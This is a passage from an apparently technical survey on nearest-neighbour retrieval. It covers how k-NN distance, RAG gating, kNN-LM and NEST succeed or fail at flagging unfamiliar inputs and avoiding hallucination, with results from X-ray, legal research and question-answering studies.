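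Distance was a better warning than the model's own confidence, a common alternative. Ievtushenko and colleagues also trained a larger language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on the same task. From the tenth of the code nearest the training data to the tenth farthest from it, the model's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9%, but its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

#### Materials unlike those in training

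Results from the *MOOD* benchmark (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026) are more discouraging. Yu and colleagues trained neural networks to predict properties of crystalline materials, such as stiffness and refractive index. They held out one group at a time, for example all carbides or all cubic crystals, and tested whether 15 detectors could tell the held-out materials from familiar ones. Across 264 combinations of property, network and group, the k-NN detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The best detector, cosine similarity to the nearest training example, reached 0.53.

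Part of the explanation is that the held-out materials were often no harder to predict. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's error on them was no larger than on familiar materials, so a warning would have been a false alarm. In the other 153, the detectors did better as the difference in error grew. Each doubling of the ratio of held-out error to familiar error went with a rise of about 0.18 in the cosine detector's AUROC, and this relationship accounted for 45% of the variation. Calculating the ratio requires the correct answers for the held-out materials, so nobody can use it to decide beforehand whether to rely on a detector.

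Yu and colleagues also used the detectors to decide which predictions to withhold. On a scale where withholding predictions at random scores 0 and withholding the worst ones first scores 1, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37.

### A gate between a language model and a lookup

Distance can also decide which of two sources should answer. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, study this choice in a simplified mathematical model of retrieval-augmented generation. For each possible answer $y$, a fixed language model gives a probability $p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$, and $\hat r(y \mid x)$ is the share of the $k$ nearest stored examples that have that answer. A gate $\lambda(x)$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

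$$p(y \mid x) = \big(1-\lambda(x)\big)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + \lambda(x)\,\hat r(y \mid x).$$

The gate depends on a *trust weight*, which is close to 1 when the neighbours are close and falls towards 0 as they get farther away:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\!\big(-\rho(x, x_{(i)})^2\big).$$

The trust weight reflects how far away the neighbours are as a group, unlike the inverse-square weights in the flat-price average. Three neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a trust weight of 0.91. If all three are ten times farther away, it drops to 0.13. The weight therefore depends on the units, and measuring the flats in square feet instead of square metres would lower it for all of them.

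In the simplest version, the gate is either fully open or fully closed. Let $\ell_{\text{LM}}$ and $\ell_r$ be the two sources' *cross-entropies*, a penalty that is large when a source gives the correct answer a low probability. The best gate uses retrieval when

$$\ell_r(x) + \zeta\,\big(1-w(x)\big) < \ell_{\text{LM}}(x),$$

where $\zeta$ sets how heavily distance counts against retrieval. Suppose only one answer is correct, the language model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 90% of the neighbours have it. The cross-entropies are 0.69 and 0.11. With $\zeta = 1.16$, the gate uses retrieval if the trust weight is above 0.49, which means neighbours within about 0.84 if they are all equally far away.

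#### Three regimes

Biau and Boyer measure the risk of hallucination with a *discordance* score, $w(x)\,(1 - p(y_r \mid x))$, where $y_r$ is the most common answer among the neighbours. The score is high when the neighbours are close and the system gives that answer a low probability. The gate can affect this score in three ways.

In the *gain* regime, retrieval predicts better than the language model and gives $y_r$ at least as much probability. The example above is in this regime, and switching to retrieval with a trust weight of 0.9 reduces its discordance from 0.45 to 0.09.

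In the *trade-off* regime, retrieval predicts better but the discordance rises. Suppose two answers are correct 60% and 40% of the time, the neighbours split 60 to 40, and the language model assigns 95% probability to the likelier answer. Retrieval has the right probabilities, so the gate switches to it. With the same trust weight, the discordance rises from 0.045 to 0.36. This is a strange result for a measure of hallucination, because the switch only removed the language model's overconfidence.

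In the *no-switch* regime, the language model keeps control, either because it already predicts well or because the neighbours are too far away.

#### Outside the support

Biau and Boyer prove that as the store grows, with $k$ growing more slowly, the trust weight settles at

$$w(x) \to \exp\!\big(-d(x,S)^2\big),$$

where $d(x,S)$ is the distance from the query to the support $S$. Inside the support the limit is 1. At a distance of 1 it is 0.37, and at a distance of 2 it is 0.018, however many examples the store holds. The neighbours' votes meanwhile settle at the label frequencies of the nearest point in the support, if there is only one such point. This is the same edge behaviour as before, but now with a number that flags it.

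The flag does not always stop the gate from using retrieval, because $1-w(x)$ can't exceed 1 and the penalty therefore can't exceed $\zeta$. When there is one correct answer and $\zeta = 1.16$, the gate still uses retrieval at any distance if the neighbours give that answer more than about 3.2 times the probability the language model gives it. The rule also needs the true probabilities to compute both cross-entropies. A real system would have to estimate them, and would have the least information for doing so when the query is far away.

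They tested the gate on images of handwritten digits, using a simple classifier in place of the language model and replacing 30% of its training labels with random ones. The gated system was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 94.4% for k-NN and 93.3% for the classifier. When they added noise to the test images, the average trust weight fell from 0.83 to 0.26 at the highest noise level, so it responded to the shift. At a moderate noise level, the gated system was right on 44% of images, k-NN on 39% and the classifier on 32%. Gating still improved on both predictors, but the system could not decline to answer when both were unreliable.

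The trust weight does not depend on the stored labels, so it stays close to 1 even when they are wrong or out of date, as they were after the railway station opened.

### X-rays that look alike but show different diseases

*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026), a small study of chest X-rays, tests whether similarity gives any warning when retrieved neighbours make an answer worse. Its store held 400 X-ray examinations with their radiology reports, from the same Boston collection as CXR-RePaiR's store. The queries were 100 examinations of other patients. For each query, the embedding model BioMedCLIP found the three most similar examinations in the store. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, then wrote a report from the new X-ray and the three retrieved reports.

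They compared this with using the X-ray alone and with using the X-ray plus reports chosen because their findings conflicted with the patient's. An automatic labeller checked each report for 14 conditions. The clinical F1 score in the table is high only if a report mentions most of the patient's real findings and few others.

| What the model received | Clinical F1 | Reports with an unsupported finding that also appears in the retrieved reports | Reports with any unsupported finding |
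|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.201 | 0% | 32% |
| X-ray and similar patients' reports | 0.402 | 76% | 80% |
| X-ray and mismatched reports | 0.043 | 98% | 98% |

Retrieval doubled the clinical score but also put other patients' findings into three quarters of the reports. The score could rise despite these errors because the model alone missed most findings, and in 55 of the 100 cases retrieval recovered a real finding that the model had left out.

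Some overlap with the retrieved reports could be coincidence. To estimate how much, Idoko and colleagues had the model write reports from the X-ray alone, then compared them with the retrieved reports it had not seen. Unsupported findings matched in 18% of cases, compared with 76% when the model was given the retrieved reports. The wording is stronger evidence of copying. When the model was given similar patients' reports, 95% of its outputs contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the patient's own report. None of the reports written from the X-ray alone did. The copied text included "right breast is absent" and "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT".

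If similarity were a useful warning, these errors would be rarer among the closest matches. Idoko and colleagues sorted the 100 cases into four groups by how similar the best match was:

| Similarity of the best match | Reports with a copied, unsupported finding |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 80% |
| Second quarter | 80% |
| Third quarter | 60% |
| Highest quarter | 84% |

The average similarity was 0.944 in the cases with such an error and 0.941 in those without. Each group has only 25 cases, so the dip to 60% could easily be chance, and the study could have missed a weak relationship. But there is no sign of the strong relationship that a safety threshold would need.

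Idoko and colleagues suspect that the scores are too bunched together, since all fall between 0.860 and 0.979, but bunching alone can't be the reason. A threshold uses only the order of the scores, so it would work equally well on scores between 0.93 and 0.94 if the harmful matches ranked last.

Their other explanation is more convincing. The embedding mostly reflects the patient's anatomy and how the image was taken, and disease has a smaller effect. Two X-rays of similar-sized patients in the same position can be very close even if only one shows a tumour. As evidence, they report that 24 of the 28 X-rays with no labelled disease had at least one diseased patient among their three matches. The mix of X-rays in the store explains some of this. If 28% of the stored X-rays were also free of disease, three picked at random would all be disease-free only about 2% of the time. With the retriever,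 all three were disease-free 14% of the time, which is better than chance but of little help to a healthy patient.

#### Matching on disease instead

Idoko and colleagues then compared ways of filtering the retrieved reports. One filter uses the overlap in findings between a retrieved report and the patient's correct report, rather than similarity. This overlap is the number of findings the two reports share divided by the number that appear in either.

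| Filter | Reports kept, on average | Unsupported findings left in them | Share of the patient's findings they mention | Normal X-rays left with no abnormal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% | 4 of 28 |
| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% | 13 of 28 |
| Overlap of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% | 28 of 28 |
| Overlap of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% | 28 of 28 |

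The looser overlap filter removed 61% of the unsupported findings without losing any of the useful ones. The stricter one kept about as many reports as the similarity filter, but it let through a third as many unsupported findings and retained more of the real ones.

However, this filter requires the patient's findings in advance. Idoko and colleagues took them from the correct report, which wouldn't exist when a system is writing a new one. Part of the improvement is automatic, because removing reports that disagree with the correct one necessarily reduces disagreement. When they instead took the findings from a report the model wrote from the X-ray alone, the share of real findings still mentioned fell to 16%, because that report missed so many. They suggest using a dedicated X-ray classifier instead, which might work, but a classifier good enough to choose the reports would already have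 done much of the diagnosis.

The filters were also only simulated. Nobody generated new reports from the filtered sets, so their effect on the final text is unknown. The 100 test examinations came from 27 patients, a larger store would probably contain better matches, and a newer model trained for radiology might copy less. None of these limits is a reason to expect similarity to start tracking disease.

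### What the embedding has to keep apart

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states that a threshold must fail exactly when a new question that needs a different answer is at least as close to the stored question as one that needs the same answer. Every threshold that accepts the good match then also accepts the bad one. The sentence about grant funding was such a case, since its negation scored as closer than a harmless rewording.

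An embedding can fail in this way because its training didn't reward learning the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance-based detector to look for dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning the features that separate cats from dogs, so it placed the dogs among the cats.

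*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a general version for k-NN distance. Suppose the embedding varies almost entirely along the directions that separate the known categories. Then the typical gap between the k-NN distances of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is at most

$$\varepsilon + 4\tau^2 ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how much the two kinds of input differ along those directions and $\tau^2$ (unrelated to the threshold) limits the variation in all other directions. If both are small, the distances look the same, however strange the new inputs are in ways that the embedding ignores.

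To test whether the embeddings lack the information needed to recognise unfamiliar materials or the detectors fail to use it, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings, with the unfamiliar materials labelled. For three of the five properties, these classifiers also did no better than chance. One was resistance to compression, which a network can predict from overall density and bond stiffness, so its embedding may not keep the details of composition that identify a carbide. A distance rule is unlikely to work on that embedding. For refractive index and one other property, the classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.60, compared with about 0.52 for the detectors, so the embeddings did contain some information about which materials were unfamiliar, but distance captured little of it.

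Distance misses such differences because it adds up all directions, including many that don't matter. Li and colleagues improved a distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the directions that best exposed the unfamiliar images. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so a designer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images the detector would encounter.

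Larger models make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images to see how well any method could separate them. In one difficult comparison, its AUROC was still below 0.95 (1 is perfect), even with embeddings from the largest network they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet. Using an earlier layer can also help. In the study of security flaws, the third layer of CodeBERT, before any training on the task, detected unfamiliar code best, although its advantage over the final layer was small (0.739 against 0.708). Adding examples of unfamiliar things to the training data helps only with things that resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers labelled as "other". It then correctly treated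 bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.

As the error bound for k-NN showed, a close neighbour is reassuring only if the correct answer changes little over short distances. A designer can test this on the stored examples by using each as a query and seeing whether its close neighbours have the same answer. For the X-rays, this would have shown that healthy patients often match sick ones. The test cannot show where the embedding would put a kind of input that the store has never contained, which is the case the distance check was meant to catch.

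## Adding retrieved neighbours to a language model

In RAG, a language model reads retrieved passages and then writes its answer. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *kNN-LM* (LM for language model), which uses the store more directly by consulting it at every word.

### A vote on every word

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It turns the text so far into an embedding and uses that to compute a probability for every possible next word. Khandelwal and colleagues added a store without changing the model.

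1. Run the model once over a collection of text. At each position, store the embedding of the preceding text together with the word that came next. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this gives 103 million entries.
2. To predict the next word of a new text $x$, compute its embedding and find the $k$ nearest stored embeddings. They used $k = 1{,}024$.
3. Let the neighbours vote, with closer ones counting for more. If $v_i$ is the word stored with neighbour $i$ and $d_i$ is its squared distance from the query, the vote for word $y$ is

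$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[v_i = y]\; e^{-d_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-d_i}} .$$

4. Mix the vote with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) .$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the same for every word. On WikiText-103, 0.25 worked best.

As with the weighted flat prices, the vote doesn't depend on whether any neighbour is close. Adding 100 to every squared distance would leave it unchanged. With $\lambda$ fixed, the vote also keeps a quarter of the weight in the final prediction, however far away the neighbours are.

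### A false sentence made from true ones

Suppose the store contains three true sentences about invented bridges:

- The Arlow bridge opened in 1931 and carries trains.
- The Benton bridge opened in 1958 and carries cars.
- The Corley bridge opened in 1962 and carries cars.

The system has correctly written "The Arlow bridge opened in 1931 and carries" and must predict the next word. The Arlow sentence is the closest match, with a squared distance of 1.0, and the other two are at 1.3. Their weights are 0.368, 0.273 and 0.273, so "cars" gets 60% of the vote and "trains" gets 40%. If the language model has no information about these bridges and gives each word 50%, the mixture gives "cars" 52%. A system that picks the most likely word then writes that the Arlow bridge carries cars.

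This is a fabrication, because no stored text makes that claim. Every word came from a true sentence, where it followed a similar context. But the system copies only one word at a time, so copying doesn't guarantee that the stored text supports the whole sentence.

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) describes a real case in which a language model answered correctly alone but wrongly with a store added. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone answered Tesco, which is correct. With the store, it answered Asda. One of the retrieved contexts was a news item about shop opening hours in which the words "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda", which is a giant chain but not the largest.

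### Better predictions from the same text

Researchers usually judge a language model's predictions by the model's *perplexity* on text it was not trained on. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

Khandelwal and colleagues started from a model with a perplexity of 18.65 on WikiText-103. Adding the store lowered it to 16.12, which is surprising because the store contained only text that the model had already trained on. Adding a cache of recent words from the document being tested lowered it further to 15.79, a total improvement of 2.9 and a record at the time.

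A larger store helped more. A model trained on 100 million word-pieces of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. Training on about 3 billion word-pieces instead lowered it to 15.17. Giving the first model a store of the same 3 billion word-pieces, without further training, lowered it to 13.73.

The store can also adapt a model to a new kind of text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Adding a store of other books lowered this to 20.47, which closed more than 60% of the gap to a model trained on books (11.89). The best $\lambda$ was higher here, at about 0.65, because the model's own predictions were worse.

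The lookup could not work alone. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) points out that the lookup gives zero probability to any word missing from the retrieved neighbours, and that a single such word in the text makes the perplexity infinite. The language model covers the cases in which the store has no suitable word.

### Where the improvement came from

Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, tested how much the method depends on near-repeats. They removed from the store every phrase of eight or more words that also appeared in the test text, along with about a hundred words on either side.

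| Test text | Model alone | With the full store | With overlapping phrases removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (WikiText-103) | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| Books (PG-19) | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

On Wikipedia, about three quarters of the improvement disappeared. Wikipedia articles repeat many standard phrases, so many test queries had an almost exact match in the store. On books, which repeat each other less, 85% of the improvement remained. The method can therefore help without repeated phrases, but much of the well-known improvement on Wikipedia came from them.

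Drozdov and colleagues also found that the store helped most when the best match was very similar to the query. They therefore sorted queries into 32 groups by the similarity of the best match and gave each group its own $\lambda$, so that the store can count for less when its neighbours are far away, like the gate that Biau and Boyer later studied. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 16.12 to 15.50, but with the overlapping phrases removed, the change made almost no difference (18.03 against 18.05).

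Xu and colleagues found that much of the kNN-LM's improvement may not come from retrieval. A language model normally predicts from the output of its last layer, while the kNN-LM's embeddings come from a slightly earlier point in that layer. Xu and colleagues trained a second set of word predictions from this earlier point and mixed them with the model's usual ones, without using a store. This lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, more than half of the improvement from the full kNN-LM, which reached 19.10 with a store of about 300 gigabytes.

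Some of the remaining drop in perplexity came from how the search was done. Approximate search worked slightly better than exact search, possibly because its imprecision stops the system from relying too much on particular examples. These results make the drop in perplexity weak evidence that lookup itself is reliable.

### Better prediction without better writing

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, found that adding a store lowered a language model's perplexity but did not improve its writing. The perplexity of GPT-2, a small model, on Wikipedia text fell from 14.8 to 12.6 with the store. The model then continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages with and without the store. Three professional editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the ones written without the store 51% of the time.

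The store didn't appear to reduce invention either, though the measure is rough. Wang, Song and colleagues compared the names in each continuation with those in the real article. The overlap score was 0.14 without the store and 0.13 with it.

The explanation lies partly in how perplexity combines gains and losses. The store made the correct next word more likely in only 42% of cases and less likely in the other 58%. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the neighbours can lower the correct word's probability by at most a quarter, say from 40% to 30%, but they can raise it many times over. If the model gives the correct word 1% and the neighbours give it 90%, the mixture gives it 23%. Perplexity depends on the logarithms of these probabilities, so one gain of that size outweighs ten of the largest losses. When the system generates text, though, it has to choose every word, and many slightly worse choices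 can cancel out the benefit of a few much better ones.

Wang, Song and colleagues found that the neighbours' votes also became more scattered as the text grew longer, and that this scatter rose faster than the uncertainty in the model's own predictions. They suggest this happens because the query increasingly consists of the system's own writing, and so resembles the human-written store less and less. If so, queries that start close to the store move far from it as the system writes.

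#### Questions that need two facts

Geng and colleagues tested the method on 22 datasets with three larger models of seven to eight billion parameters. One store contained Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and another contained maths textbooks. Adding a store often helped a little with tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, but it usually lowered scores slightly on tasks that required reasoning. The largest drop on school maths problems was from 14.8% to 12.1%.

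The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asked how many instruments there were. The model alone correctly answered 11. With the store, it answered 10. One of the retrieved contexts also called for a number, but it was an unrelated textbook sentence about the best route between several points, which ended in "a total completion time of 10".

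Another question asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared in *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia has both facts, but in different paragraphs. The neighbours came from text about *Stargate*, so the system named a *Stargate* actor who hadn't appeared in *Twin Peaks*.

Better search would prevent some errors but not all. Geng and colleagues built stores that guaranteed a correct answer among the neighbours. This raised the score from 55.8% to 95.6% on a multiple-choice science test, but only from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from two articles. The system still failed on about half of HotpotQA because irrelevant neighbours also affected the result and the language model's own prediction carried most of the weight.

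### Copying phrases instead of words

Some later designs, such as *From Lookups to Lessons*, don't use a store at inference. *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces NEST, which keeps the store and copies longer pieces of text from it.

NEST first retrieves 40 passages on the topic and then searches for matching words only within them, which keeps out similar wording from unrelated documents. It also sets the mixing weight anew for each word. The weight on the language model is

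$$\lambda_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_{\min}/d_{\max} - \alpha}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest squared distances among the neighbours, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Here $\lambda_t$ is the language model's share, whereas in the kNN-LM $\lambda$ was the store's. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.1$, values that Li, Chen and colleagues used for one model, a ratio of 0.1 gives the language model 12% of the say, and a ratio of 0.8 gives it 99%.

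This rule handles some far queries well. In the earlier example with eleven points between 0 and 1, the three nearest neighbours of a query at 3 have squared distances of 4, 4.41 and 4.84. The ratio of the smallest to the largest is 0.83, so the rule would give the store almost no weight. However, the ratio stays the same if all the distances grow by the same factor, so the system can still rely on a distant neighbour if it is much closer than the others.

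When the store has enough weight, NEST copies the chosen word together with the words that follow it in the same document. It then checks the copied phrase word by word and cuts it off where the mixed prediction gives the next word too low a probability. In the bridge example, a phrase copied from the Arlow sentence would end in "trains".

Li, Chen and colleagues asked the 2023 model Llama-2-Chat to write short biographies. The score below measures how many of their claims Wikipedia supports, with a penalty for very short answers.

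| System | Biography score, 70 billion parameters | Biography score, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 34.2 | 28.8 |
| kNN-LM | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| NEST | 41.6 | 35.7 |
| RAG | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| RAG and NEST together | 59.2 | 58.4 |

NEST, which copies phrases from retrieved passages, beat the kNN-LM, but letting the model read the passages (RAG) worked much better than NEST. Combining NEST with RAG slightly hurt the smaller model but helped the larger one, partly because RAG alone had made the larger model write shorter biographies.

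Copying did have an advantage on questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, where NEST scored higher than RAG with all three model sizes. RAG scored below the language model alone because the retrieved pages on subjects such as astrology and myths misled it.

NEST can show a source for each copied phrase, but the phrases are short. In the larger model's biographies, 59% of the text came from the store, in stretches averaging seven word-pieces. A biography of a few hundred words therefore has dozens of joins, and the errors in the summaries of the Everest article occurred at joins.

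### Three faults in RAG

A RAG system avoids word-by-word splicing because the model receives whole passages as input before it generates text. It can still fail if the store contains nothing relevant, the search returns the wrong passage, or the model misinterprets the right one. A lookup that returns whole stored answers can fail in the first two ways but not the third, because it copies the answer without interpreting it.

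Legal research is a good place to look for all three faults because the stores are large and carefully edited, and companies have made strong claims for their products. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the LexisNexis product and two rivals from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions the products were known to fail. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted a refusal, or a correct answer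 without proper citations, as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's high hallucination rate is partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, since a single false claim made the whole answer fail.

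#### Gaps in the store

Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers, while the other products search court decisions and statutes. This probably explains why so many of its answers were incomplete. A system is right to decline to answer when its sources don't cover the question, as the exact lookup table did.

A system can also fail to detect that no relevant record exists. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case with a plaintiff named William Luther and attributed the opinion to Wilgarten. Like the featured snippet on Snoopy and Lincoln, the answer combined a real record with a false premise from the question. Because the cited case was real, the answer did not count as a hallucination under the narrowest definition.

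#### The wrong passage

In law, a passage can match a question closely and still be the wrong one. Lexis+ AI was asked about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets certain courts settle all the issues in a case once they have taken it on. It described the similarly named but unrelated "clean hands" doctrine, which denies help to people who have themselves acted unfairly, and cited a real case.

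A retrieved passage can also be out of date. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to a case that was still valid but described the old standard, so checking whether that case had been overruled would not have revealed the error.

Westlaw's product seems to have had the reverse problem. Magesh and colleagues saw it repeat rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. They suspect that the software removed citations to these cases but left the text that relied on them, which would hide the source of the claims that most need checking.

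#### The right passage, misread

Westlaw's product claimed that a lender who receives the property securing a loan has recovered part of the loan money, and cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. In another answer, the product attributed to a court an announcement that the defendant, a games company, had made about its players' rights. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited the decision that had struck the law down.

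These errors are harder to catch than invented cases, which a lawyer can discover just by looking them up. The links lead to real decisions on the right subject, so a lawyer has to read the decision closely to notice the mistake.

Some answers also contained fabrications. Westlaw's product, for example, referred to a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Copying a whole passage would have prevented that error and the *Robers* error, but not the errors from outdated or mismatched sources. The tests ran between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards, so the rates don't describe the products lawyers use now.

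### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

To separate misreading from a failed search, someone has to judge whether the retrieved text was good enough. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define this for a question $Q$ and a retrieved text $C$. The text is *sufficient* if and only if

$$\text{there is an answer } A' \text{ that is plausible for } Q \text{ given the information in } C .$$

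The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so anyone can apply it without knowing the correct answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply this definition, and it agreed with human judgements on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then gave several language models questions from three datasets along with retrieved or supplied text. In one dataset, the text was insufficient for 55% of the questions.

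The models declined less often once they had something to read:

| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this change is welcome, because the retrieved text made some questions answerable. But when the text was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the subject makes a model more confident, even if the text doesn't contain the answer. Wrong answers also outnumbered refusals in most cases where the text was sufficient, so better search would not have solved the problem.

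Declining to answer whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would lose many correct answers, since the strongest models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Some of these answers were correct by chance on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the text supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest from its training, or the model could have answered without the text. Unlike a plain lookup, a generative model can fill gaps in this way, but it can also fill them with errors.

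Joren and colleagues therefore decided when the system should decline to answer by combining two signals: whether the retrieved text was sufficient and how confident the model was in its answer. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% for the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

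Current models are far more capable than these, so their error rates are probably lower than the 2024 figures. Access to search still doesn't make an answer reliable. In the 2026 tests on false premises, Gemini 3 Flash failed to accept many true assumptions even with web search.

### Training a model to know fewer facts

A model that stores few facts has to take them from the retrieved text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained such models on documents in which software had replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184. Each label stays the same throughout a document, so the model can track who did what without learning facts about anyone in particular. When the system answers a question, the same software replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages, then restores them in the answer.

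Each such model had an ordinary counterpart with the same design, trained on the same text. When neither had passages to read, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters got 27.3% of one set of factual questions right, and its counterpart got 2.1%. The software missed 10–13% of the names it was meant to hide and left dates and numbers visible, but the counterpart had still learned very few facts.

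With retrieved Wikipedia passages, the models trained without names did better. The table compares the same pair of models on three benchmarks. In the last column, search was optional for the models.

| Benchmark | Score, ordinary → names hidden | Questions declined | Unsupported answers when the model could call a search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 → 44.9 | 11% → 19% | 21.5% → 13.2% |
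| TriviaQA | 52.8 → 63.4 | 10% → 17% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 → 84.2 | 13% → 20% | 14.9% → 8.6% |

These models declined more questions and still scored higher, and their rate of unsupported answers fell by about 40%. They also searched more often, for example on 56% of Natural Questions instead of 41%. An ordinary model may skip a search because it has partly memorized an answer, and hiding the names removes most of this partial memorization.

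The model still gave unsupported answers. Almost every name it can output appears in the question or the passages, so many of the remaining errors are presumably names from that text used in the wrong place, much like the supermarket answer. Suppressing what a model has memorized makes it depend on its sources, but doesn't ensure that it uses them correctly.

Hiding names during training helped more when the search failed. The score rose from 54.3 to 62.7 when the retrieved passages lacked the one known to contain the answer, and from 86.1 to 89.4 when they included it. Even with names hidden, the score was about 27 points lower without that passage, a gap more than three times the gain from the change in training. These models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the ones in the table were trained on only 10 billion word-pieces, which is tiny by current standards. Cohen and colleagues found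 similar gains with 20 billion, but it is an open question whether the gains would persist in a model the size of a commercial assistant.

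## Lookup and generative models compared on the same tasks

Researchers in robotics, forecasting and drug design have tested lookups and generative models on the same queries. A generative model can learn to behave like a lookup, which makes the results harder to interpret. This behaviour is clearest in *diffusion models*, which generate images, robot motions and molecular structures. For these models, a formula gives the output of a perfect fit to the training data.

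### How a diffusion model can become a lookup

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program takes an example $x_i$ (an image, say, written as a long list of numbers) and adds random noise of typical size $\sigma$ to get $z$. The network $D$ has to recover the original from $z$, and training minimises its average squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\big\|D(x_i + \sigma\varepsilon,\ \sigma) - x_i\big\|^2 .$$

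To generate something, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

The noisy input $z$ could have come from any of the $n$ examples. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is therefore the average of all of them, weighted by how likely each one is to be the source. If the noise follows a bell curve, this average is

$$D^*(z,\sigma) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z - x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

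This is a weighted nearest-neighbour average with $k = n$. Suppose the only training examples are the numbers 0 and 10, and $z$ is 4. When the noise has size 10, both examples count almost equally and the output is 4.75. At size 2 the output is 0.76, and at size 1 it is 0.0005. The last steps of generation involve very little noise, so the output ends up at a single training example. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the exact solution to this objective can only replicate training images.

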